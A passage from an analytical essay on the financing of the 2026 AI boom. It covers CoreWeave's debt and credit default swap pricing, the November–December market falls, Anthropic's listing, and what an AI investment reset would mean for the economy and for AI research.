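In November 2026, the same month Gurley complained about the "Bank of Nvidia", the company said it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Being selective should protect Nvidia from some losses, and it will also test the company's claim that customers want the chips even without its help. If sales keep growing while Nvidia guarantees less, then most of the demand did not depend on that help, but if weaker customers drop out, investors will learn how many of the earlier sales depended on it.

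### CoreWeave's boxes

CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Its second-quarter revenue was $2.6 billion, so its debt was more than three years of sales at that rate. A portfolio manager quoted in MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) called the company a "bellwether for AI sentiment".

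In an interview that 鲍 transcribes, CoreWeave's chief executive, Intrator, explained how money flows through the company's financial "boxes". Each box is a separate legal entity, so the lenders to one cannot claim the rent from another. The customer pays the box rather than CoreWeave. The box first pays for the data centre and electricity, then the interest and part of the loan, and then passes what is left to CoreWeave.

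This arrangement protects the lenders to each box better than it protects CoreWeave. Three customers supply 75% of the company's revenue, so if one got into trouble, several boxes could run short of money at once, even though they are legally separate. CoreWeave has also issued its own bonds, which it has to repay from whatever money the boxes have left over. If it can't repay them, it can fail even while every box is still making its payments. Chamath Palihapitiya therefore overstated the protection when he told *All-In* that CoreWeave's structure meant the company itself couldn't go bankrupt.

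CoreWeave's backlog of signed orders, which stood at $55.6 billion in September 2025, reassures many investors. John Furrier, an analyst at theCUBE Research, told SiliconANGLE in August 2026 that he saw it as a sign of demand. But CoreWeave has to buy and install the chips before it can collect rent on them. Palihapitiya estimated that it would need to raise another $35 billion to deliver what it had already sold. The contract prices are fixed, so CoreWeave cannot pass on any increase in its interest costs.

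Borrowing costs have swung widely. In June 2026 the data centre builder Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% interest for a site that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). The same month, CoreWeave sold bonds yielding 9.675%. By mid-October those bonds yielded about 15%, when the average for risky companies was 8.41%. On 6 November another CoreWeave bond, due in 2032, yielded more than 16% (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*).

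A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn by paying today's price and holding the bond until the company repays it. It rises when the price falls. If a CoreWeave bond pays $9.63 a year and returns $100 after six years, a buyer who pays $100 earns 9.63% a year, and one who pays about $80 earns 15%. CoreWeave pays the same $9.63 either way, so a higher yield doesn't raise its costs until it needs to borrow again.

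CoreWeave needs to borrow more soon. Paying 15% on the next $35 billion, instead of the 8.5% that Palihapitiya gives as its current average, would add almost $2.3 billion a year to its interest bill, more than a fifth of its annualized second-quarter revenue. The real increase would probably be smaller, because lenders charge less for a loan to a separate financing vehicle with a reliable customer than for a bond repaid from whatever money is left over. Palihapitiya thought CoreWeave was sound, with assets of nearly $80 billion against its debts, and expected it to solve the problem within a month. Three weeks later, its borrowing costs had risen further. Many of its assets are chips, whose value depends on the same rents that lenders are worried about.

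### What 953 basis points implies

Investors can insure a company's debt by buying a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. In mid-October the premium for CoreWeave was about 953 basis points, or 9.53% of the insured amount, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $953,000 a year.

The premium implies a rough probability of default. Lenders usually recover some of their money after a default. If they recover 40%, the seller pays the other 60%, so a premium that exactly matched the expected loss would equal the yearly chance of default multiplied by 0.6. Dividing 0.0953 by 0.6 gives 0.159, a default risk of about 16% a year. Traders treat this risk as continuous, so the chance that CoreWeave avoids default for five years is e^(−0.159 × 5), or 45%, and the chance that it defaults is 55%. Palihapitiya compared the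 risk to a coin toss, and Minevich later cited a Reuters figure of nearly 63%.

These odds are almost certainly too high, because sellers of default swaps charge more than the losses they expect. They want a large margin because companies tend to default when the sellers' other investments are also losing money. Lenders who already hold a lot of CoreWeave's debt may push the premium up further by rushing to insure it. If these two effects accounted for half of the 953 basis points, the five-year risk of default would be 33%.

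The estimate also depends on the assumed recovery rate. If lenders recovered only 20%, each default would cost the seller more, so the same premium would imply a five-year default risk of 45%.

Bettors on Polymarket put the odds that CoreWeave would declare bankruptcy at 15% by the end of 2027 and 23% by the end of 2028. Those odds were somewhat lower than the 17% and 29% chances of default that the swap premium implied for the same dates. A company can default without declaring bankruptcy, which may explain part of the difference. Ben Horowitz thought betting against a bankruptcy was a good wager even at Polymarket's odds.

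### The same data centre at 7% and 15%

Interest rates make a large difference to the data centre that costs $10 billion and earns rent for five years. If the owner borrows the full cost and repays it in five equal yearly instalments, each instalment is the loan multiplied by r / (1 − (1 + r)^−5), where r is the interest rate. That comes to $2.44 billion a year at 7% and $2.98 billion at 15%.

| Yearly income after running costs | Left after repayments at 7% | Left after repayments at 15% |
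|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $1.56 billion | $1.02 billion |
| $3 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.02 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $0.06 billion | −$0.48 billion |

Lower rent or a higher interest rate alone would not leave the owner short, but together they would. With $4 billion of income, which matches the payback period CoreWeave reports, the owner could cover its repayments even at 15% interest. If rents were 30% lower when it signed the contract, its income would be $2.5 billion. It could then just cover its repayments at 7%, but at 15% it would fall almost $500 million short every year.

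New neocloud projects faced higher borrowing costs and lower rents in the autumn of 2026. CoreWeave's bond yields rose from October, and rents on some multi-year contracts reportedly fell sharply in November. Owners who had already signed contracts and borrowed at fixed rates were protected from both changes for the time being, but Palihapitiya warned that the industry relies heavily on variable-rate loans.

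### How trouble could spread

Trouble is most likely to begin with an AI lab that cannot raise as much as it planned, and OpenAI is already having difficulty. Such a lab would order less, let short contracts lapse and ask its suppliers for easier terms on the rest.

A neocloud that depended on the lab would then have chips that no one was renting. If its rental income no longer covered the loan on the chips, the lenders could take them and rent them out for whatever they could get. That would push down rents across the market and hurt even owners whose customers were still paying, because their chips would be worth less as collateral and their next contracts would bring in less. Lenders would probably also charge all neoclouds more to borrow, as they did in October.

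Neoclouds that couldn't borrow would stop buying chips. Nvidia would then lose sales and have to pay on some of its guarantees, and its shares in its customers would lose value. Its guarantees are therefore least reliable when the most customers need them. Vellante, Furrier's colleague, thought Nvidia's financing would postpone the end of the boom. But because chips are used as security for loans, a fall in demand would hurt chip suppliers, neoclouds and their investors at the same time.

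The losses would also reach pension funds, insurers and wealthy investors, whose money private credit funds have lent to many data centres. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data centre developers, private credit funds and the utilities that supply the electricity. Only a small part of that is likely to be at risk, because it includes loans to some of the safest companies in the world. Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, said on 16 November that complicated financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

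In May 2026 the ECB estimated the effects of a shock in which AI revenue disappointed and private credit suffered heavy losses. Pension funds would lose 5% to 6% of their assets and insurers about 4%, while banks would lose no more than 1.3% of their equity, the capital that absorbs losses, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The ECB considered the direct losses to eurozone institutions "limited", the Financial Times reported in *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

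Shaping Tomorrow points out that American private credit totaled about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, about as much as the subprime mortgage market before the 2008 crisis. But most private credit has nothing to do with AI, and how lenders fund themselves matters more than the size of the market. In 2008, banks and investment firms had funded their mortgage holdings with short-term loans, and when their own lenders refused to renew those loans, they had to sell the holdings at any price. A pension fund with money in private credit doesn't have to sell in a hurry, because its members can't all withdraw their money at once.

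Some other lenders are more fragile. The Fed found that hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since its data began in 2013. It also found that business development companies, a type of private credit fund open to ordinary investors, were limiting withdrawals as investors took out more money than they put in. The ECB's scenario covers European institutions, which are less directly involved in the boom than American ones, and companies have borrowed much more since May.

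### What would stop it

If OpenAI gave up 50,000 chips while other companies were waiting for computing, the neocloud could rent them out again within weeks, which could stop the trouble at the first step. Anthropic, with roughly $264 billion in cash and credit after its listing, could take many of them. Re-renting chips worked well in the shortage of early autumn, but it works less well when rents are falling and would not work if several labs cut back together.

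The hyperscalers could also absorb considerable losses. The ECB accepts that their earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. Their older businesses would still bring in cash, and a company like Microsoft or Amazon could buy a failed neocloud's data centres cheaply. Nvidia's largest guarantee is less dangerous than it sounds, because the $105 billion covers rent due over many years, and Nvidia would have time to find another tenant.

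Hyperscalers can repair their finances by spending less. Richard Saperstein, the chief investment officer of Treasury Partners, told Reuters that a slowdown would free up their cash and make the cycle last longer. But the money they save would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, builders and neoclouds. Suppliers could adjust to gradual cuts, but if the hyperscalers all cut back in the same quarter, they would protect themselves while hurting companies with far more debt.

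Cheaper borrowing would help everyone in the chain, though central banks may be slow to provide it. In November 2026 the Fed was still raising interest rates, and the yield on ten-year American government bonds was close to 5%. Lenders add a charge for risk to that yield, so even a neocloud that regained their trust would pay more to borrow than it did in June.

The Fed and the ECB both judged banks strong enough to withstand a correction, though the ECB warned that losses at non-bank lenders could still spread to them.

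Minevich expects a wave of distressed and half-empty data centres between 2028 and 2031. The timing is plausible because by then many of the leases signed in 2025 and 2026 will have begun, and the first contracts on today's chips will be ending. He thinks the survivors will have cheap power and creditworthy customers on long contracts.

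## What happened to AI and software shares after the warning

American technology shares were higher in early December 2026 than on the day of Gurley's interview, even after heavy falls in November. The Nasdaq Composite rose 8.1%, from 22,374 at the close on 16 March (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/16/2026*, 2026) to 24,187 at the close on 4 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). The S&P 500, a broader index, rose 8.9% over the same period, from 6,699 to 7,297.

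| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq close | Change since the interview |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March (the interview) | 22,374 | |
| 10 July | 26,282 | +17.5% |
| 6 October (record) | 27,600 | +23.4% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | +8.7% |
| 13 November | 25,136 | +12.3% |
| 19 November (Anthropic's listing) | 23,879 | +6.7% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | +1.1% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | +8.1% |

### The spring rally and the June fall

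Shares fell at first, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and oil passed $100 a barrel in late March. By 30 March the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its level on the day of the interview, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026).

Chip shares then led a rally. The PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, ended 2025 at 7,083, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). By 22 June it had doubled to 14,342, according to Investing.com's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)* (2026). A trader commenting on TradingView's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index* page dates the rally from 27 March, 11 days after the interview.

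The index reached 14,655, then fell sharply from 23 June. Most other shares held up. Six of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose that day, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. Within weeks chip shares were in a bear market, usually defined as a fall of 20% from a peak. Market Matters' *Chart of the Week* attributed the fall to borrowed money and crowded positions. Investors who buy with borrowed money often have to sell when prices fall because their lenders demand more collateral, and their selling pushes prices down further.

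This fits Gurley's picture of speculators crowding into a real industry. A fall in prices may also be weak evidence about the industry itself, since forecasters still expected the 30 companies to earn about $410 billion in 2026. The chip index was back at 12,621 by August. On 10 July, the Nasdaq was 17.5% above its level on the day of the interview, according to figures in the San Mateo Daily Journal (2026).

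### The October record and the November falls

The Nasdaq closed at a record 27,600 on 6 October. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) attributed the rise largely to steadier oil prices and lower bond yields. Analysts expected technology companies to report profits 66.5% higher than a year earlier.

Eight days later, a report of faster inflation revived fears of higher interest rates, and the S&P 500 had its worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). On 22 October, a fall in AI shares lowered the Nasdaq by 2.6%.

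The first severe drop came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The chip index was down 11% at one point that day, according to a headline that ran with 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%，报9402.13点* (2026). Shares then recovered for a week.

In the worst week, which began on 16 November, the Nasdaq fell 10%, Croucher wrote in Newsweek. The index closed at 25,136 on Friday 13 November (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed*, 2026) and at 22,618 a week later (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026), a fall of 10.02%, which confirms Croucher's figure. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) gives a fall of only 5% because it covers the first four days of the week. The index lost another 5.3% on the Friday.

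Croucher called it the steepest weekly fall since 2020, while Xinhua called it the worst since early April 2025. The Nasdaq also lost 10.0% in that April week, so the difference is trivial.

Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. 樊 reports that by then the shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, the longest run since 2008, and had lost 46% of their value. Nvidia had announced that week that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled.

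A fall on this scale often doesn't become a bear market. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade pointed out that only five of the 15 market corrections since 1983 had done so. The following week was Wall Street's best in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*).

AI shares dropped again on 4 December, less than two weeks into their recovery. The chip index fell 6.4% a day after passing 10,000 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). That left it at about 9,360, 32% higher than at the end of 2025 but 36% below its June high.

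### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic listed its shares at $83 on 19 November, in the middle of the worst week. They closed 17% higher that day, at about $97, while the Nasdaq fell 2.3%. In *Anthropic goes public, but is it too late*, Hof (2026) thought the debut had lowered other AI shares somewhat. That is plausible, because some investors may have sold shares in other AI companies to buy into the $81 billion offering.

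The shares fell 8.5% to about $89 on the second day. Within a week they were below the offer price, Terrats (2026) noted in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By then, anyone who had bought at the first day's close was down at least 15%.

The shares soon recovered. On 4 December they rose for the seventh session in a row and reached a new high. Forlini put them about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120. The Associated Press had valued the company at about $1.75 trillion after its first day, so a price of $120 implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

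Anthropic was one of the two labs whose spending alarmed Gurley in March. Investors who could read its accounts were paying nearly six times its February valuation, though two weeks of trading can't establish what a company is worth. Anthropic's shares also stopped moving with the rest of the industry. On 4 December they gained 4.1% while Nvidia lost 7.8%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*.

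### Which causes fit Gurley's argument

Only some of the causes reporters gave for the autumn's falls in share prices fit Gurley's argument, in which investors stop funding the gap between spending and revenue.

| Cause | How it lowered share prices | Part of Gurley's argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Investors pay less for distant profits when bonds pay more | No, though dearer borrowing makes a cash shortage more likely |
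| Financing worries | Investors doubted that companies could keep raising money for data centres | Yes |
| The midterm elections | Democratic victories made limits on data centres more likely | No |
| Nvidia's leadership crisis | Investors feared for the company without Jensen Huang | No |
| Doubts about returns | AI revenue might never justify the spending | Yes |

The yield on two-year US government bonds had risen from 3.68% on the day of the interview, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, to 4.8% on 4 December. If investors want a return of 9% a year instead of 8%, they will pay about 9% less for a profit due in ten years, but only 1% less for one due next year. Shares in a company whose profits lie far in the future therefore lose more value than shares in one that is already making them.

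But higher interest rates don't explain the worst days well, because bond yields fell on both 20 November and 4 December as frightened investors bought government bonds. Higher rates had helped to make the market fragile, but something else made people sell on those two days.

The elections and the trouble at Nvidia had nothing to do with the labs' burn rates. Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres, which would limit the industry even if AI were very profitable. Huang had resigned over a personal scandal that brought scrutiny from lawmakers and regulators. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, Nvidia's shares soared and the wider market rebounded, so much of the previous week's loss evidently reflected fear about Nvidia alone. The accounting examination might be more relevant to Gurley's complaint about the "Bank of Nvidia",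 but Xinhua does not report which practices the regulator was examining.

The number of shares that fell each day also helps to separate the causes. Selling was broad on 19 November, when more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 dropped, and on the next day, when ten of the index's 11 sectors fell. On 4 December the losses were mostly in AI shares, and more S&P 500 shares were rising than falling an hour before the close, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

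The fall on 4 December fits Gurley's argument best. It followed news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and shares in companies that depend on AI spending fell furthest. CoreWeave lost 12.2%, the neocloud Nebius 11.5% and OpenAI's supplier Oracle 9.5%. In Tokyo, the OpenAI investor SoftBank went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within the day. Nvidia again had its own problems, with a late financial report and a difficult Senate hearing, but these can't explain why Oracle fell.

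Luke Lango, a technology analyst, told Kiplinger that the news challenged the belief that demand for AI is growing exponentially. He thought customers were probably switching labs rather than leaving, since Anthropic was still growing. If he is right, investors have begun to choose between labs, which is milder than refusing to fund any of them. Gurley expects roughly the same for the industry, with one or two winners and many losers.

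### Gurley's advice on software shares

Gurley advised setting a price for software shares and buying when the market reached it. Investors were already selling these shares heavily three weeks earlier, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026).

AI agents threaten these companies mainly because many of them charge per user. Suppose an employer has 1,000 customer service staff and pays $100 a month for each of them, or $1.2 million a year. If agents allow it to manage with 600 staff, its bill falls to $720,000. The software company loses 40% of the revenue even though the customer depends on its product as much as before. It could charge for the agents' work instead, but it would have to pay for the computing they use, so it would keep less of each dollar. Programmers with AI tools can also write a simple replacement in days, which makes it harder to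 raise prices.

Large software companies' systems hold the customer, order and staff records that an AI agent needs to do its job, and a business takes a serious risk when it moves them. This protects a company like Salesforce better than one that sells a small, separate tool.

The shares have to beat the market to justify the advice. The S&P 500 rose 8.9% from the day of the interview to 4 December, before dividends, so Salesforce and ServiceNow shares bought that day had to rise as much to match it. Both had already fallen roughly 25% since the start of the year. A share that had dropped from $100 to $75 would have matched the index at about $82, still down 18% for the year. A poor result for 2026 as a whole would therefore not prove the advice wrong.

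However, Gurley did not tell people to buy that day. Benzinga and Rogelberg understood him to mean that they should wait for the reset. For the market as a whole, waiting for trouble in AI did not bring lower prices. Even at the close on 20 November, eight months later, the Nasdaq was 1.1% higher than on the day of the interview and the S&P 500 was 3.1% higher. The better opportunity came at the end of March, when war and expensive oil had pushed prices down. An investor who had offered to buy an S&P 500 fund at 5% below the market price would have got it within two weeks.

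Software shares do not always follow the index, and their performance varied widely in the autumn. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, fell 12.8% on 20 November after it beat analysts' expectations but cut its forecast. On 4 December, technology shares as a group fell by more than 3.8%, but the cybersecurity company SentinelOne rose because its revenue and forecast had both improved, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). These examples support Gurley's rule of setting a price for each company rather than buying the whole industry because it looks cheap.

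His advice to ordinary savers has worked better so far. He told them in May to hold an S&P 500 fund rather than pick AI companies. On 4 December the index was 6.7% below its record, about half the Nasdaq's fall of 12.4%.

### Whether this is the reset

A reset in Gurley's sense has three marks: AI companies lose value, they cut their spending, and some of them fail.

Valuations have fallen at many listed companies. The chip index's 36% drop is close to the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, and the index was probably even lower on 20 November, when AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10% in a day. In August the index was 118% higher than a year earlier, according to Investing.com's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*. That earlier rise roughly places chip shares among the industries that crashed about half the time.

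So far the fall in share prices has mostly hit the AI labs' suppliers, while Gurley's warning in March was mainly about the labs and other start-ups. Anthropic is worth more than twice as much as in May. OpenAI is asking investors for two and a half times its October 2025 valuation, though it may have to accept less.

Spending has not fallen. In late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still expected to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, and none is known to have cut its plans since. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast slightly because of late deliveries rather than caution. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, however, attributed the November share falls to slower data centre building and scarcer funding, so he thinks the change in spending has begun.

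The companies made those forecasts before the worst of the falls. Their first chance to respond will be their next results, which they usually report in late January and early February. Amazon could cut spending faster than a company that has already signed leases for 2028, because its servers have short lead times.

Failures have been few and small. Poolside lost its computing cluster, but Nvidia's rescue left its early investors with a large profit. CoreWeave, despite the alarming yields on its bonds, was still in business in early December. Many of the loss-making start-ups that worried Gurley raised enough in early 2026 to last for a year or more. If he is right about them, they should fail after funding has been scarce for some time, so the lack of failures a month after the November falls is weak evidence either way.

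## What a reset would do to AI development and the economy

Croucher reports that companies listed on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the worst week of November. The largest technology companies still planned to build more in 2027, and people kept using the models as before. Even in a full reset, share prices, data centre construction and the technology could move independently of each other.

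Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise money, so they build fewer data centres. Amazon can ignore its share price for a while because its other businesses bring in cash, but a neocloud that depends on new loans can't. AI development then slows, though only after a delay, because the chips already in data centres keep running.

### What survived the dot-com crash

The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Telephone companies stopped laying cable, yet people used the internet more every year. Croucher cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that traced how the telephone companies' spending soared before a wave of bankruptcies. Demand eventually caught up with the networks' capacity, but many of the companies that built them did not survive to profit from it.

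Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250million. The cables kept carrying traffic, but the old shareholders lost everything and the lenders lost most of their money.

The wider economy suffered fairly little damage. The American recession of 2001 lasted eight months, although unemployment kept rising until 2003 and peaked at 6.3%. The Federal Reserve helped by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year.

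Equipment that people already own can also help the next invention spread. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the web became a household name so quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems. Data centres left over from a crash might do the same for some later use of AI, if their chips were still worth running.

### The argument that a crash would help

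Croucher thinks AI needs discipline because companies are buying chips, building data centres and securing power before they know who will use them. He argues that if money were scarcer, they would focus on products that pay for themselves. Gurley similarly complains that a start-up with too much money does several things badly. Households might also gain from a reset, because research cited by Croucher and published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research found that data centres push up electricity prices, and more for households than for businesses.

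Investors could lose money without the public losing too. In *When the Chips Are Down*, Krugman points out that even an amazing technology may not reward the people who paid for it, because later companies can offer something almost as good for less. His example is Chinese companies whose models need much less computing. If they force prices down, most of the benefit will go to customers rather than the labs' shareholders.

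Diehl goes further in *It Would Be Good if the AI Bubble Burst* and says a collapse would be the best thing that could happen to AI research. He thinks easy money has let the labs keep building bigger models when they need a new design. AI has improved a great deal since people began making this argument, so the labs were not as stuck as Diehl believed. His point about incentives is stronger. A lab that can always buy more chips has less reason to look for a method that needs fewer, and the cheap Chinese models show how much a company can do with less.

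A crash is a crude way to impose discipline, however, because companies can fail just for running out of cash at the wrong time. If investors stop funding start-ups for a year, one with an excellent product and six months of cash fails, while one with a poor product and three years of cash survives. Croucher accepts that a long crash could cut off funding to promising start-ups as well as speculative ones.

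### Who would buy the surplus chips

How much the cheap equipment left over from a reset would help depends on what caused the reset. Thompson writes that demand for AI began to exceed the supply of computing at the end of 2025, when programming agents such as Claude Code became popular. If investors lost patience while demand still exceeded supply, customers would be waiting for any chips that a failed company gave up. If customers had cut back, as Zitron expects, there would be few buyers at any price.

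The most likely buyers of cheap chips are companies that already have cash, buildings and electricity, mostly the hyperscalers. Anthropic has the cash but has promised to pay for computing under long contracts, some of them at boom prices. A newer company with no such contracts could benefit more from a slump, particularly if it ran open models instead of training its own. A university might like 10,000 cheap chips but would lack the buildings and electricity to run them.

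New chips would limit what buyers paid for old ones. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？OECD这么估算* (冯, 2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the computing power a dollar buys in leading AI chips has risen by 49% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much after three years. A chip that cost $30,000 would then compete with about $9,000 worth of new equipment, and after five years with about $4,000 worth. The old chip should sell for less than that, since it uses more electricity for the same work and will wear out sooner. After a five-year slump, buyers would be paying mainly for the buildings and their power connections.

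### Household wealth

The American stock market is much larger relative to the economy than it was in the dot-com years. The International Monetary Fund's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) put the value of listed American companies at 226% of the country's yearly output, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% fall would therefore wipe out wealth equal to 45% of a year's output, compared with 26% then. However, the IMF also estimated in January that American shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom, so prices have less far to fall.

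People who feel poorer spend less. If American households bore 60% of the loss from a 20% fall in share prices and cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would drop by about 0.8% of output, compared with 0.5% at the market's size in 2001. The effect could be smaller, because rich people own most shares and can absorb a loss without changing how they live. Also, someone whose shares have doubled since 2022 would still be well ahead after a 20% fall.

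A reset would also affect other countries. American consumers' spending makes up almost 20% of the world's output, S&P Global (2025) calculated. Foreigners have also bought more American shares over the past decade, so the IMF expects a sharp fall in share prices to make people outside the United States poorer and less willing to spend. Ireland's Department of Finance studied the risk to the Irish economy and found that a plunge in American shares would weaken demand, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland faces lower employment and weaker growth if AI bubble bursts* (2026).

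### Growth that depends on building

Building data centres has become an important part of American growth. S&P Global noted that an unusually high share of growth in the first half of 2025 came from investment in computing equipment and software. In the blog post *AI: the biggest economic bet in US history*, the Marxist economist Roberts (2026) calls AI investment the driver of the whole expansion. He cites a September business survey showing private companies growing at their fastest pace since July 2021. But the same survey found that growth was led by services, which include much besides AI, so it is weaker evidence for his claim than he suggests.

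Economic growth can slow even if companies don't cut spending, because growth measures the change from one year to the next. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026 and perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If half of any change in spending goes to imported equipment and foreign sites, which add nothing to American output, only the other half would affect American growth.

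| The four companies' spending in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Direct effect on American growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | +$270 billion | +0.4 points |
| $730 billion | None | None |
| $500 billion | −$230 billion | −0.4 points |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one would take almost 0.8 percentage points off growth, about a third of the 2.3% that the IMF forecasts for the United States in 2027. Builders and electricians who lost their jobs would spend less, which would slow growth further. But they could find work on houses or power lines, though the IMF warns that moving workers and money between industries is costly.

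If American and Chinese demand for AI equipment fell, other countries would export less. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the two countries account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would be among the first to suffer. Its main share index had its largest ever fall in points in early November, when investors feared that American politicians would restrict data centres.

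### Estimates of the damage

Neither the OECD nor the IMF predicts a crash in its main forecast. On 4 December the OECD raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2%, and Euronews' *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says* (2026) credited AI investment with supporting the economy through high interest rates and energy prices. The OECD expects growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. In October the IMF forecast that world growth would rise to 3.4% in 2027, even though it assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate.

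Both bodies have also estimated what would happen if things went badly, as has Ana Galvao, an analyst at the financial news and data company Bloomberg. Their estimates use different assumptions.

| Forecaster | Assumptions | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, in a scenario from October 2025 that it cited again in January 2026 | AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder | Growth 0.4 points lower |
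| OECD, December 2026 | Energy stays expensive, shares fall further around the world, and investors demand more for taking risks | Growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | American shares fall 20%, uncertainty jumps, weaker borrowers pay more, and data centre investment stops for a time | Output 1.3% lower in the first year |

The OECD's figures for both years, reported in The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026), are the least useful for judging Gurley's warning. They combine an AI crash with an energy shock unrelated to burn rates, so the crash alone would presumably do less economic damage.

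Galvao's scenario is the closest to a reset, because it includes a halt in building as well as a fall in share prices. The loss would be about $1.6 trillion, and American growth would almost stop. She told 冯 that the damage could be greater if banks could not work normally. If world growth in 2027 were 1.3 percentage points below the OECD's forecast, it would be about 2%, a bad year but much better than 2009, when the world economy shrank.

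The IMF says its estimate of the loss would rise if companies cut their investment in technology sharply, and rise further if AI raised productivity less than expected. If AI began to deliver the productivity its backers promise, world output could be 0.3% higher in 2026 than forecast, a gain slightly smaller than the loss from even the moderate correction.

### Debt and interest rates

In October 2025, a year before these warnings, the IMF was less worried. Its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought the boom might end in a bust but probably not in a financial crisis, because he was "not seeing enormous links from the debt channel", according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. Companies have since borrowed far more to pay for AI, and by October 2026 the IMF was listing this borrowing among the risks to the world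 economy. The added debt makes his comparison with the dot-com crash, in which shareholders took most of the losses, less reassuring.

Croucher makes the same distinction when he says a correction helps only if it stays a correction. An investor whose shares fall by half is poorer but owes no one money as a result. Loan defaults spread the damage further because they leave lenders with less to lend to everyone else, including companies that have nothing to do with AI.

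An early reset would probably do less harm than a late one. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argued that the longer the investment surge and its "financial engineering" continue, the worse the end is likely to be. Companies add debt and half-finished buildings every month, so this is plausible unless revenue grows faster than debt.

Central banks might also find it harder to help than in 2001. The IMF wrote in January that a crash would call for fast cuts in interest rates. But it now expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, largely because of expensive oil. According to a headline that ran with 冯's article, the OECD expects the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December and again in early 2027. The Fed has room to cut, and a crash would itself slow inflation by reducing demand. But the Fed might still wait several months to be sure inflation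 was slowing, which may be too long for a neocloud that needs to renew a loan.

### How much AI progress would slow

Labs need computing power to train models and run experiments that lead to better ones. The OECD warns that if investors lost confidence, companies would delay or abandon data centres, which would leave less computing power for developing AI. How much less would depend on what happens to prices.

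If companies halved their spending on new computing and kept it there, and each dollar bought 49% more every year, as it has with leading chips, they would be adding as much computing as before in about 21 months. But chips are only part of a data centre. The OECD's early evidence shows that the whole cost, adjusted for performance, has fallen by only 20% since 2023, or about 7% a year. At that pace the recovery would take around nine years. The actual time would probably be between these two estimates, because the boom has raised the prices of components, power equipment and building materials, and a reset would lower them.

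Research could suffer more than these figures suggest. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If it has to give up 20 units, it will try to keep its customers, because they bring in money, and take all 20 from research. Research then loses half its computing, although the lab as a whole loses only a fifth.
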